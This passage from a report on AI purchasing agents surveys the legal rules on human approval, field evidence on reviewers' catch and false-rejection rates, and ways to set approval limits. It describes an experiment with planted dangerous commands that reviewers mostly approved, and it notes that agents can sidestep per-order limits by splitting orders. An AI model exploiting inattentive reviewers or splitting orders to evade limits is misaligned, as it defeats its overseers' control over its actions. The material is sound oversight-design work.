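The last two rules cover only food, so they don't apply to the pump maker's purchases of seals. Its contract lets it cancel without notice, and the American code upholds such a term unless the result would be unconscionable. Amazon's suppliers had a further difficulty, because a buyer that places a separate order each week may have no continuing contract to end. In France, by contrast, Supplier A could probably claim damages if the pump maker ended a relationship of many years without notice. None of the first three rules requires a person to make the decision, so software could send the notice if it did so early enough.

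The UK's *Groceries Supply Code of Practice* (2009) requires a retailer that wants to drop a supplier to inform it of its right to a review by a "Senior Buyer", an employee who ranks above the supplier's usual buyer. The notice must leave enough time for the review, and the supplier may also discuss the decision with the retailer's compliance officer. The code doesn't forbid software from making the first decision, but a person must review it if the supplier asks. Australia has a similar rule. According to the ACCC, the country's competition regulator, large grocery businesses must normally offer a review by a senior buyer and give written reasons before they drop a product.

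With a review of this kind, Supplier A would probably have learned that the problem was late deliveries, sent its receipts, and kept the business. The pump maker would also have found the fault in its warehouse before using the same data for other decisions.

The UK code's de-listing rule covers significant cuts in a supplier's volume, even if the retailer keeps buying from that supplier. The code measures the cut against what the supplier sells to that retailer. If an allocation program moved 80% of a small sauce maker's orders to a rival, the retailer would almost certainly owe the sauce maker notice and reasons, even if nobody at the retailer knew a decision had been made. The regulator's *Guidance on De-listing practice* helps retailers judge what counts as significant. A retailer using such a program could set an alert for any supplier whose volume falls by more than a fixed share.

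The code also covers forecasts, which many retailers now leave to software. A retailer must compensate a supplier for costs caused by the retailer's forecasting errors, unless it prepared the forecast in good faith, with due care and after consulting the supplier, or the contract clearly rules out full compensation. It must also tell the supplier the basis of the forecast, which may be difficult if nobody at the retailer can explain how the model produced it.

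The code has applied to Amazon's British grocery business since 1 March 2022, according to Amazon's *Summary of the GSCOP Annual Compliance Report 2025*. A sudden halt like the one in 2019 would now probably breach the code if it affected a British biscuit supplier, but the code does not protect toy suppliers. The Groceries Code Adjudicator has opened an investigation into Amazon over late payments, but its priorities for 2026/27 also include de-listing, according to its *GCA publishes 2025/26 annual report*.

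The EU's corporate due diligence directive is meant to prevent harm to people and the environment in supply chains. After amendments in early 2026, it covers only companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and they have until July 2029 to comply. If such a company finds child labour at a supplier, it must first try to correct the problem together with the supplier. Suspending the relationship is a last resort, and the amended text no longer obliges the company to end it.

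Before it suspends a supplier, the company has to assess whether doing so would cause clearly worse harm than the problem itself. This is the only point in these rules where the buyer has to consider the supplier's workers, who may be worse off without any job. An agent that stopped all orders as soon as a news search linked a supplier with child labour would skip these steps. The directive doesn't require a person to make the final decision, but few companies would want to defend an assessment that no person was involved in.

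### Whether EU law requires human approval

Revilla and Saenz write that AI may draft a contract but must not send it to a supplier without human approval. They give this as an example of what EU rules require, citing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. Neither law contains such a general rule for contracts between companies.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives natural persons the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Supplier A is a company, so it has no such right, even if the decision ruins it. A self-employed engineer who inspects the seals could be covered, but the firm making the decision may still automate it if the engineer explicitly consents or if this is necessary for a contract with the engineer. In both cases the engineer can contest the decision and demand that a person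 intervene, so human review is available on request, as in the UK code.

Human approval may not be enough to avoid Article 22 where it would otherwise apply. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the pump maker couldn't avoid Article 22 by having a buyer approve all AI recommendations about freelancers without reading them.

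The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment, credit for individuals and law enforcement. Choosing between companies as suppliers isn't on the list. The employment entry covers software that selects individual workers or helps decide whether to end their contracts. It also covers access to self-employment, so a tool that chooses among freelance engineers could be high-risk. The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

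Even for high-risk uses, the Act generally requires only that competent people can oversee the system and stop it, not that they approve each result. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Another EU law, the directive on platform work, does require a human decision. Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or end the account or contract of someone who works through a digital platform. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. It protects couriers and drivers, including self-employed ones, but not Supplier A, which has 20 workers.

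Revilla and Saenz say these laws are mainly meant to protect employment, housing and healthcare. Their advice to have a person check contracts before they go out is reasonable for a company new to such software, but it overstates what EU law requires for ordinary contracts between companies. The UNCITRAL Model Law, which isn't EU law, upholds contracts even if nobody has reviewed them.

### Spending controls

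American law requires listed companies to control their spending, but it doesn't require a person to approve each purchase. Under the Securities Exchange Act, their accounting controls must give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific" authorisation. A standing rule that lets an agent reorder up to 4,000 seals a week from Supplier A could plausibly count as general authorisation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires the chief executive and finance chief to certify personally that they have evaluated the company's controls.

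The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) argues that it is unclear whether an AI agent's operating parameters would satisfy this requirement, and that the US securities regulator has offered little guidance. It adds that an agent's logs look very different from traditional approval records. Automation alone is unlikely to be the obstacle, because auditors have long accepted automated checks such as software that matches invoices with orders. An auditor can test a spending cap by trying to exceed it, but showing that a language model will reliably choose a suitable new supplier is much harder.

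The law requires companies to have controls that work. Human approval is one way to meet that requirement, and a signature from an authorised buyer is the easiest evidence that a supplier switch was approved, though the law doesn't specify one. Companies also commonly separate the power to add a supplier from the power to pay one. Giving a single AI agent both powers would undo that control, no matter who signs the final report.

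### Bans on goods made with forced labour

A supplier with low prices can end up costing more if its goods fall under an import ban. The United States prohibits imports made wholly or partly with forced labour. Since 2022, it has presumed that anything made even partly in the Chinese region of Xinjiang falls under this ban, unless the importer proves otherwise with clear and convincing evidence. A similar EU ban, without that presumption, will apply from December 2027. These rules cover the materials inside a product, so a buyer needs to know where Supplier B's materials come from as well as where its factory is.

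Suppose the pump maker imports all its seals from Supplier B and has two weeks of stock. If customs officers hold the seals for six weeks because of doubts about a material in the rubber, production stops for four weeks. At $50,000 for each idle week, the delay costs $200,000, which equals five years of savings from Supplier B's lower price.

No rule here requires a person to approve the supplier. The importer must take reasonable care and is responsible for what it brings in, whether a human buyer or an AI agent chose it. Software can help by tracing materials and checking suppliers against official lists. But it can only trace what suppliers disclose, and a record may be missing because of an innocent paperwork error or because someone deliberately left it out. Many companies will want a person to look into such cases before the first order, since they will need evidence to show a customs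 officer later. Product-safety rules can also require further checks or a regulator's permission before a company switches suppliers.

### Rivals that use the same purchasing tool

Competition law applies to buyers as well as sellers. If two pump makers agree to pay Supplier A no more than $3.80 a seal, they may be running an illegal buyers' cartel, even though the agreement lowers the price. They don't break the law merely by using the same software, but they may if it combines data from their confidential contracts and steers both towards the same price, particularly if each knows that the other's data is in the system.

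The best-known American case concerns sellers. In August 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords partly from their confidential data. The department sued even though landlords could reject the recommendations. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would no longer use competitors' current private data to recommend rents. A purchasing tool that used competing buyers' confidential data to recommend prices could raise similar objections, although purchasing has received much less attention.

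Joint buying can also be legal, and small companies often use it to get the discounts that large ones receive. The European Commission considers it unlikely to harm competition if the members' combined share is no more than 15% of the market in which they buy and no more than 15% of the market in which they sell. The group should tell suppliers that it is negotiating for its members. Two companies that each pretend to bargain alone while a shared tool coordinates their offers would find it much harder to defend their conduct.

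Human approval doesn't satisfy competition law, and it isn't a defence. If a buyer approves a price that came from a competitor's confidential contract, the approval doesn't make the exchange of data legal. The pump maker would be better protected if it asked its software provider, before signing up, whether the tool uses other customers' prices, and put the answer in the contract.

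## What human reviewers catch and miss

The law seldom requires a person to approve a choice of supplier, so the case for human sign-off depends mostly on whether reviewers stop bad decisions without stopping too many good ones. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the reviewer stops, and the false rejection rate is the share of its right decisions that the reviewer stops.

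Suppose the pump maker's agent makes 100 recommendations a year and 10 of them are wrong. A buyer who stops 6 of the 10 wrong ones and 9 of the 90 right ones has a catch rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 10%. Neither rate means much alone, since a buyer who rejects everything scores 100% on both and one who approves everything scores 0% on both. A company also has to weigh the two rates against the cost of each kind of mistake.

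### Why a reviewer might help or do harm

A reviewer may know something that isn't in the data. When the pump maker's warehouse scanned deliveries a day late, Supplier A looked unreliable in the software's records, but a buyer who had visited the warehouse that month might have known that the scans were late. An agent can email a supplier, but a salesperson may tell a familiar buyer things over the phone that they wouldn't put in writing.

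A named reviewer can also be held to account, which gives them a reason to look carefully and gives the supplier someone to complain to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says this accountability requires being able to trace the system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. A buyer who signs 300 approvals a day may well not meet that condition.

The same buyer can get tired, come to trust the AI, or prefer an old habit to a correct recommendation. Fatigue and trust lead buyers to catch fewer of the AI's errors, while stubbornness leads them to reject more of its correct recommendations. Telling buyers to be more sceptical will therefore probably increase both the errors they catch and the correct recommendations they reject.

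### Overrides of earlier software

Much of the best field evidence comes from retailers whose staff could override stocking or pricing software. The software made forecasts and calculated optimal plans, but unlike a language model, it could not write a persuasive argument for its recommendations.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car-parts retailer whose software proposed removing products from particular stores. Merchants, the employees in charge of the product range, could override these proposals. For each product, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, though they raised profit for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A plausible reason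 is that past sales are a poor guide to demand for a new part, while a merchant may know that the cars it fits will soon need repairs.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let 24 merchants change the sales forecasts for some of 17,476 products, while the software still calculated the stock from the forecast. Profit was 4.92% higher than with full automation. The merchants may have done better because they corrected only the forecast, but the two experiments also involved different decisions.

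The fifth of products that had earned the most the year before accounted for 97% of the gain from the adjustments, and adjustments to some low earners reduced profit. Kesavan and colleagues estimate that reviewing only the top 30% of products would have produced a gain about 7% larger than reviewing all of them. They identified that cut-off after seeing the results, but a company can rank its products by last year's earnings before it assigns any reviews.

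They also show why a knowledgeable person can make a forecast worse. If ε is the software's error and η is the merchant's adjustment, the variance of the error after the adjustment is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

Every adjustment adds noise, var(η), so adjustments help only if they offset the software's error often enough for the last term to outweigh that noise. In this experiment the adjustments added about 2,360 and removed about 4,130, so the forecasts improved. An older study of four companies, which Baek and colleagues cite, found that large adjustments tended to help and small ones tended to hurt. People probably make large changes when they know something specific, and small ones when they only feel they should contribute.

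How human judgement is combined with forecasting software may matter too. Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, reports that Brau and colleagues compared ways of doing this and found that one, called integrative judgment learning, beat simple adjustment in the laboratory and in most field cases.

FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* gives enough figures to estimate both rates for a stocking decision. At another unnamed seller of car parts, or possibly the same one, managers overrode the software in 48% of decisions in one product category. They were right in 53% of all decisions, wrongly accepted the software's choice in 10%, and probably wrongly overrode it in 38%. That implies roughly the following split, which adds up to 101% because of rounding.

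| Share of all decisions | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manager followed it | 43% | 10% |
| Manager overrode it | 38% | 10% |

The managers' catch rate was about 50% and their false rejection rate about 47%, only slightly better than chance. Following the software every time would have been right in about 80% of cases. These figures count cheap and expensive parts equally, so they don't show how much money the overrides lost. The managers did add value for new products and for parts with volatile demand. They did worse under pressure from independent store owners, who wanted to hold less stock. In those stores, 37% of overrides reduced the stock, compared with 7% in the company's own stores. A buyer could face similar pressure from a production manager who likes Supplier A.

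Managers may also override software because it pursues a different goal from theirs. In 2008, Caro and Gallien ran a controlled experiment in all of the fashion retailer Zara's Belgian and Irish stores to test software that recommended clearance prices (*Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, 2011). The software raised clearance revenue by almost 6%. But when Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers rejected 39% of its prices in countries where Zara owned the stores and 54% in countries with franchises.

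Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, examined seven clearance campaigns at Zara to find out why managers deviated from the pricing software's recommendations. The software maximised revenue, but managers were used to clearing the shelves, so they cut prices further than recommended. They deviated more often when the software forecast that stock would last longer. Having more prices to set made managers of Zara's own stores deviate more, and franchise managers slightly less. The study measures agreement with the software and doesn't identify which deviations were mistakes, so it doesn't provide a false rejection rate.

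The online fashion retailer Zalando tested overrides more directly. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ranked managers' price changes by the profit margin the software predicted for them, relative to its own price. In the first experiment, on about 33,000 products in 12 countries, Zalando blocked a random share of the changes in the lower half of the ranking. Profit on the affected products rose, even though revenue fell by 60%. The managers had set the same discount in every country, while the software could vary it by country.

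The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked changes regardless of rank. This had no significant effect on profit overall, but blocking the better half of the changes reduced it. Each experiment lasted about two weeks, too short to show any effect on customers' habits. Still, the result suggests that a company can do better by blocking only some overrides than by accepting or forbidding them all. If the pump maker's buyer rejected a recommendation that the software rated very highly, a second buyer could review the case.

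The closest evidence on human review of a language model's decisions comes from the ordering experiment by Baek and colleagues, in which human decisions improved on the AI's. Participants changed its orders most after sudden jumps in demand, and in summer they ordered fewer blazers than it suggested. The researchers estimate that, depending on the product, at least 30% to 60% of participants did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone. The result is encouraging for reorders, but participants did not have to judge an unfamiliar supplier.

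### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a buyer approves a supplier because the AI agent misread its price. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem, such as an expired certificate, because the machine didn't flag it.

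Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that directly measured how often people catch a dangerous command. Claude Code is an agent for programmers that can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

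An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the checker had missed. Because the testers approved almost everything, adding their review to the checker's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the checker and published the result when it turned the feature on by default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. Anthropic doesn't report a false rejection rate for either side of the comparison, so part of the checker's advantage could come from blocking more commands of every kind. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% for clearly dangerous commands is very low.

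People did not defer as readily in two other recent experiments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across an important threshold to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger. The 7% can't be used to work out how often the experts caught the AI's mistakes, because it is a share of all assessments, not just those where the AI was wrong.

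*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested how cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public responded to advice. Participants made an identification and then saw advice that sometimes contradicted it. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to follow incorrect advice. A company that worries only about blind trust in AI may therefore overlook good recommendations that its buyers reject.

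The results may differ from Anthropic's partly because participants in these two experiments had already formed an opinion, while the testers saw only a request to approve in the middle of other work. Expertise also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. An experienced buyer of seals would probably catch more than a hired tester, at least for the first few cases of the day.

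### Approval at volume

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users aren't reading them. But in the experiment, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after more than 50 requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who clicked without reading would also have reached 50 requests sooner, which could account for some of the drop.

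Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole task, compared with 3% of single actions. They may reject a plan because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes either. But the difference suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. A proposal to move the seal business to Supplier B resembles a plan, while a weekly order for 2,000 seals is more like a single action. A buyer who has approved 50 of these orders may not notice when the supplier's name changes on the next one.

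Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' supervision of its agents changes as the users gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it.

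The study mostly covers software work, and it doesn't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In purchasing, watching and interrupting, like checking afterwards, suits reorders much better than supplier switches.

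### Designs that raise the catch rate

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people judging an AI that is usually right, and concludes that it is difficult to give such people meaningful help.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, studies with people have found that explaining an AI's recommendation can increase over-reliance on it, but that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, a fluent paragraph about Supplier B's excellent quality gives the buyer nothing to check, whereas a link to the certificate and the 50 delivery records behind the 90% on-time figure lets them verify the main claims in a few minutes.

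The buyer should probably also see the options the agent rejected, with the figures that decided the choice. The retail experiments didn't test this, but Zara tested something related. It first showed managers how much revenue their prices were bringing in, which had no significant effect on how often they followed the software. When it added their own result from the previous year for comparison, franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. This is evidence that people need something to compare a number with. But the test measured agreement with the software, and a display that increases agreement could also lower the catch rate.

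There is better evidence for asking reviewers for their opinion before showing them the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces people's over-reliance. The pump maker's buyer would see both offers, choose one, and then learn which one the agent recommends. This takes longer and could raise the false rejection rate, because people may defend an answer they have already committed to. It therefore suits supplier switches better than reorders.

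A company can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known ones, as Anthropic did. The pump maker could add a recommendation with an expired certificate to the buyer's queue and have the software cancel it if the buyer approves it. It would need to plant sound recommendations too, because a buyer could otherwise score well by rejecting everything. A precise estimate takes many cases. If a buyer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends, as a design principle, including known-wrong cases in reviewers' training. Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether planted errors make people more attentive.

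Indirect but fairly consistent evidence supports limiting the number of cases people review. Testers caught less after many requests, and merchants' adjustments helped mainly on a minority of products. If a buyer has two hours a day for approvals and receives 120 requests, each gets one minute. If fixed rules handle 108 routine reorders, the buyer can spend ten minutes on each of the other 12.

Rejecting should also be as easy as approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. A purchasing system that approves with one click but requires a written justification for a rejection would have the same effect. A bonus based on savings would also discourage rejections, because a buyer who turns down Supplier B gives up $40,000 of recorded savings, while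 the figures don't show the defect they may have prevented. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overriding the AI should not harm anyone's career.

### Whether buyers lose the skill

Reviewers can only catch mistakes they know how to recognise, and buyers have traditionally learned to recognise them through routine work. They learn which prices are implausibly low by comparing hundreds of quotes, and which excuses to believe by chasing late deliveries. If an AI agent does this work from a junior buyer's first day, that buyer may be asked to approve a supplier switch ten years later without ever having chosen a supplier alone.

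*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) traces this concern to *Ironies of automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She argued that automation takes over routine work and leaves people with rare, difficult cases, for which they lack practice. Reading the AI's work may not give them the practice they would get from doing the work themselves. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office tasks in which fluent help from a language model left people feeling they understood a lot when they had learned the least.

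Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more may not be reassuring, because many of those users presumably learned to program before they had an agent. Today's senior buyers may also have learned their work without one, in which case a company wouldn't notice the loss of skill until they retire.

Routine purchasing, however, was never complete training for switching suppliers. A junior buyer might see only a few switches in several years, and learns little about how to audit Supplier B from years of reordering from Supplier A. Buyers could spend the time an agent saves on factory visits and practice on old cases, where they decide first and then learn what happened. The pump maker could also have junior buyers compare one quote in ten without the agent, which would take little effort and show whether they can still compare quotes themselves.

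## How firms decide which steps need human approval

Reviewers do worse when they have too many cases, so a company has to choose which purchases they should review. Few companies have put that choice in writing.

### What companies say about approval

In March and April 2026, the research and advisory firm Gartner surveyed 213 procurement executives in North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, at organisations with yearly revenue of at least $500 million. Only 18% had fully defined when AI may act alone and when a person must approve, according to Gibson's *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (2026). That was the lowest figure among the seven preparations Gartner asked about, while 23% had fully redesigned their main purchasing processes.

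MHL News reports that 23% of procurement chiefs saw very high value from AI in purchasing costs, compared with 34% in staff productivity and speed. Among well-prepared organisations, 36% got high value from AI, compared with 13% of others. Gartner counts written policies and decision rules as part of that preparation, which gives some support for deciding early which steps need approval. But the executives rated their own preparation and results, and well-run departments may simply do better at both.

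For a 2026 report, the consultancy Capgemini surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 13 countries about AI in supply chains. According to MHL News, 84% said people must keep the authority to validate AI-generated decisions. Only 25% expected fully automated supply chains within three to five years, down from 37% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of organisations that had piloted or introduced AI agents rose from 16% to 22%. Capgemini (2025) also surveyed 1,000 executives, so the drop in expectations is probably too large to be chance, though differences between the two groups could also explain it. Disappointing experience with agents can explain only part of the drop, since most of these organisations had not tried any.

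Other surveys report similar results. Ivalua (2026), which sells purchasing software, reports that 63% of respondents in a procurement survey consider manual approval of critical decisions non-negotiable, while 34% have no formal AI governance. Genpact and HFS Research surveyed 545 executives in 11 industries about business operations in general. Nearly 80% of the executives' organisations kept final human approval over most of what agents did, and 22% were comfortable giving agents broad autonomy, according to Express Computer's *Genpact and HFS Research*.

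All of these firms sell advice, software or services to the companies they survey, so they benefit if companies believe they need help with AI. Many of the executives also had little experience to draw on. *The Future Of Procurement* (2026), by another consultancy, AlixPartners, reports that about 5% of organisations have fully deployed AI across procurement, while 60% are still planning or running pilots. The survey questions were broad enough that a company that checks a sample of last week's orders would count as keeping the authority to validate decisions, so the 84% doesn't mean that executives want to approve every order.

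Gartner seems to expect firms to automate their responses to supply chain disruptions more than their planning. Gibson's *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (2026) reports that, among organisations that automate some supply chain planning, Gartner expects only 5% to make at least 10% of their planning decisions autonomously by 2030. Gartner (2026) also predicted that by 2031, companies would resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention. Both forecasts could come true if most disruptions are small, such as a late lorry that software can rebook. Neither announcement explains how Gartner arrived at its number.

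Both announcements advise companies to start with routine or low-risk decisions, but neither gives a way to calculate where to stop automating. Gartner (2025) suggests fully automating only tasks where human intervention adds little value. This test is more useful because a company can estimate that value.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the AI's decision is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong decision and *G* the gain from a right one. Without a review, the average result is (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*. A reviewer with a catch rate of *d* saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average. The same reviewer stops a share *f* of the right decisions (the false rejection rate), which loses (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*, and the review itself costs *c* in working time and delay. Review therefore pays when

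*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*

Over three years, the pump maker's switch to Supplier B has a 5% chance of losing $515,000 and a 95% chance of gaining $85,000. Suppose the AI recommends the switch, and the recommendation is wrong if the seals have the hidden defect. The reviewer wrongly stops 10% of good switches. A review costs $2,000, including about $1,200 for a buyer's and an engineer's work and about $800 in savings lost during a week's delay. The right side is 2,000 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 85,000, or $10,075.

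If the reviewer catches half of the bad switches, the left side is 0.05 × 0.50 × 515,000, or $12,875, so the review saves more than it costs. At a catch rate of 20%, the left side falls to $5,150, and the pump maker would lose money on the review. The break-even catch rate is about 39%.

Most of the $10,075 comes from good switches that the reviewer stops, and only $2,000 from the review itself. The car-parts managers who overrode their stocking software had a catch rate of about 50% and a false rejection rate of about 47%. At those rates, the right side would be almost $40,000, so the review would do far more harm than good.

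The pump maker can reduce this cost by letting the reviewer order another test instead of rejecting the switch. If an unnecessary test costs $5,000 in fees and delay, wrongly questioning 10% of good switches costs $475 on average instead of $8,075. The break-even catch rate falls from 39% to about 10%, although a defect now counts as caught only if the extra test confirms it.

The timing of the review also matters. The pump maker avoids the $35,000 cost of qualification and double stock only if the reviewer stops the switch before that work begins. Once the money is spent, a wrong switch loses $480,000 compared with staying, a right one gains $120,000, and the break-even catch rate rises to about 56%. But the reviewer then has test results and may well catch more wrong switches. A company could ask for a quick approval before the tests and a thorough one after them.

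The result is different for a $500 reorder of work gloves. Suppose the AI is again wrong 5% of the time, the buyer catches half of its mistakes, and a wrong order wastes the entire $500. The review saves $12.50 on average but costs $15 if it takes 15 minutes of a buyer's time at $60 an hour, not counting any good orders the buyer stops by mistake. The company could return or use most of the gloves, so the review would save even less.

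But a mistake on an order can cost much more than the order itself. If the $500 reorder is for a small valve and production stops for a week without it, a missed order costs $50,000 and the review saves $1,250. A low-stock alarm would probably prevent the same loss more cheaply.

### What the calculation leaves out

Some approvals are compulsory, even if they cost more than they save. For example, a large British grocery retailer must offer a review by a senior buyer before it drops a supplier.

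An average is also a poor guide to the worst case. At a catch rate of 30%, reviewing the seal switch costs $2,350 more than it saves on average. But it lowers the chance of losing $515,000 from 5% to 3.5%, and a small company that couldn't survive the loss may reasonably pay for the review. If a failed seal could injure someone, the company shouldn't treat the injury as one more cost to set against the savings.

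The formula also treats each decision separately, but an AI's mistakes can come in groups. After an update, for example, an agent might misread every quote priced in euros. A reviewer who notices one of these mistakes can stop the rest, which makes review worth more than the formula suggests. Review is worth less than the formula suggests when the reviewer relies on the same bad information as the AI, such as a forged certificate, because the reviewer is then likely to miss the same mistakes.

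The hardest number to find is *p*, because even after 20 successful switches in a row, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. The pump maker has to guess, and it should check whether the answer changes within the range of reasonable guesses. The answer does change for the seal switch. With a catch rate of 50%, the review is worth its cost if the AI is wrong 5% of the time but not if it is wrong 3% of the time.

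### Setting the limits

Nobody will work through this formula for every order, so a company needs simpler limits that give roughly the same answer. According to Gibson, Gartner recommends deciding how far to automate a planning decision by its value, complexity, risk and need for human judgement. For purchasing, the most useful criteria are probably value, how new the supplier is, whether the company can reverse the decision, and safety.

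The formula gives a value limit. If a check costs $15, the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the buyer catches half of the mistakes, checking pays only when a wrong order could lose more than $600 (15 ÷ 0.025). If the error rate falls to 1%, the limit rises to $3,000. Both limits would be higher if they included the cost of good orders that the buyer stops.

With a new supplier, the AI has no delivery records to learn from and the supplier may be a fraudster, so *p*, the chance of a bad decision, is higher and less certain. Reversible decisions have a smaller *L*, the loss if the decision is bad, because the company can cancel the order or return the goods. Safety needs its own rule, because the people a leaking pump could injure get no share of the $40,000 saving.

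The pump maker's limits might look like this:

| Decision | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Reorder of up to 4,000 seals a week from Supplier A | Nobody |
| Larger reorder of seals | A buyer |
| Up to $600 a week of gloves or pallets from an approved supplier | Nobody |
| First order from any new supplier | An employee who has checked its registration and bank account |
| Move of more than 10% of a part's volume to another approved supplier | A buyer |
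| New supplier for a part that holds pressure or touches the pumped liquid | A buyer and an engineer |

The limit for seals is worth far more than the one for gloves because the pump maker would soon use up any extra seals.

Agents can unintentionally get around badly written limits. If the limit for gloves were $600 per order, an agent could place ten orders of $500. An agent allowed to move 10% of Supplier A's current volume each week could leave Supplier A with about 35% of its original volume after ten weeks. Limits should therefore apply to totals over a period, and the company should measure changes in volume from a fixed starting point.

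Firms also need to know which parts are hard to replace and which suppliers tolerate a late cancellation, and often only their buyers know this. Gibson reports that Gartner advises starting with two or three important processes. The company writes down which trade-offs experienced buyers accept, how they handle exceptions and when they ask a superior, before deciding what the AI may do alone.

### Kraljic's grid

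Long before AI agents, purchasing departments had a way to decide which purchases deserve attention. In a 1983 Harvard Business Review article, the consultant Peter Kraljic sorted purchases by their effect on profit and the risk to their supply. The grid below uses his categories with examples from the pump maker.

| | Low supply risk | High supply risk |
|---|---|---|
| High profit impact | Leverage items, such as standard motors that many firms sell | Strategic items, such as seals from the only approved supplier |
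| Low profit impact | Non-critical items, such as gloves | Bottleneck items, such as a cheap valve that only one firm makes |

The usual advice is to bargain hard over leverage items, work closely with suppliers of strategic items, secure the supply of bottleneck items, and spend as little time as possible on non-critical ones. Non-critical items are therefore the natural choice for an agent to buy without human approval, and automated auctions suit leverage items. Approval limits based only on value can miss bottleneck items, since a $500 valve would fall below most limits even though a shortage could stop production.

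However, the grid sorts goods, so it doesn't show which decisions about an item need approval. Seals are a strategic item, but the weekly reorder from Supplier A is still routine. An item's place in the grid can also change. Once the pump maker has qualified Supplier B, it no longer depends on one supplier, and seals become more like a leverage item. A company that hasn't updated its grid in years could give an agent too much freedom with a part that now has only one maker.

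### Approval at Walmart and Maersk

Revilla and Saenz describe two approval arrangements for automated negotiation. Walmart's AI settles replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. At Maersk, the AI negotiates and an expert approves the final agreement. Revilla and Saenz don't report how often Maersk's experts reject a deal, so it is unclear how much the experts' approval adds.

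At Walmart, people make the important decisions beforehand, when they choose the suppliers and write the scenarios. MIT Sloan Management Review describes Maersk's chatbot the same way and reports that the buyer is no longer involved once the software is running. Maersk may therefore have added the expert's approval later, or may require it only for some contracts.

Maersk scores suppliers against the business's requirements before automated negotiations and invites only those the business would trust to deliver. Its expert therefore doesn't have to judge an unknown supplier either, and the approval at the end mainly concerns the terms. As described, neither company's chatbot switches suppliers unless a person has approved the new one.

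In their auctions, Walmart and Maersk approve how they will choose a supplier before they know who the winner is. Walmart's business units set weights for criteria such as quality, service, security, sustainability and cost. The bidding software includes the resulting scorecard, so each supplier can see its rank. The winner gets the business even if a losing supplier offers a large discount afterwards.

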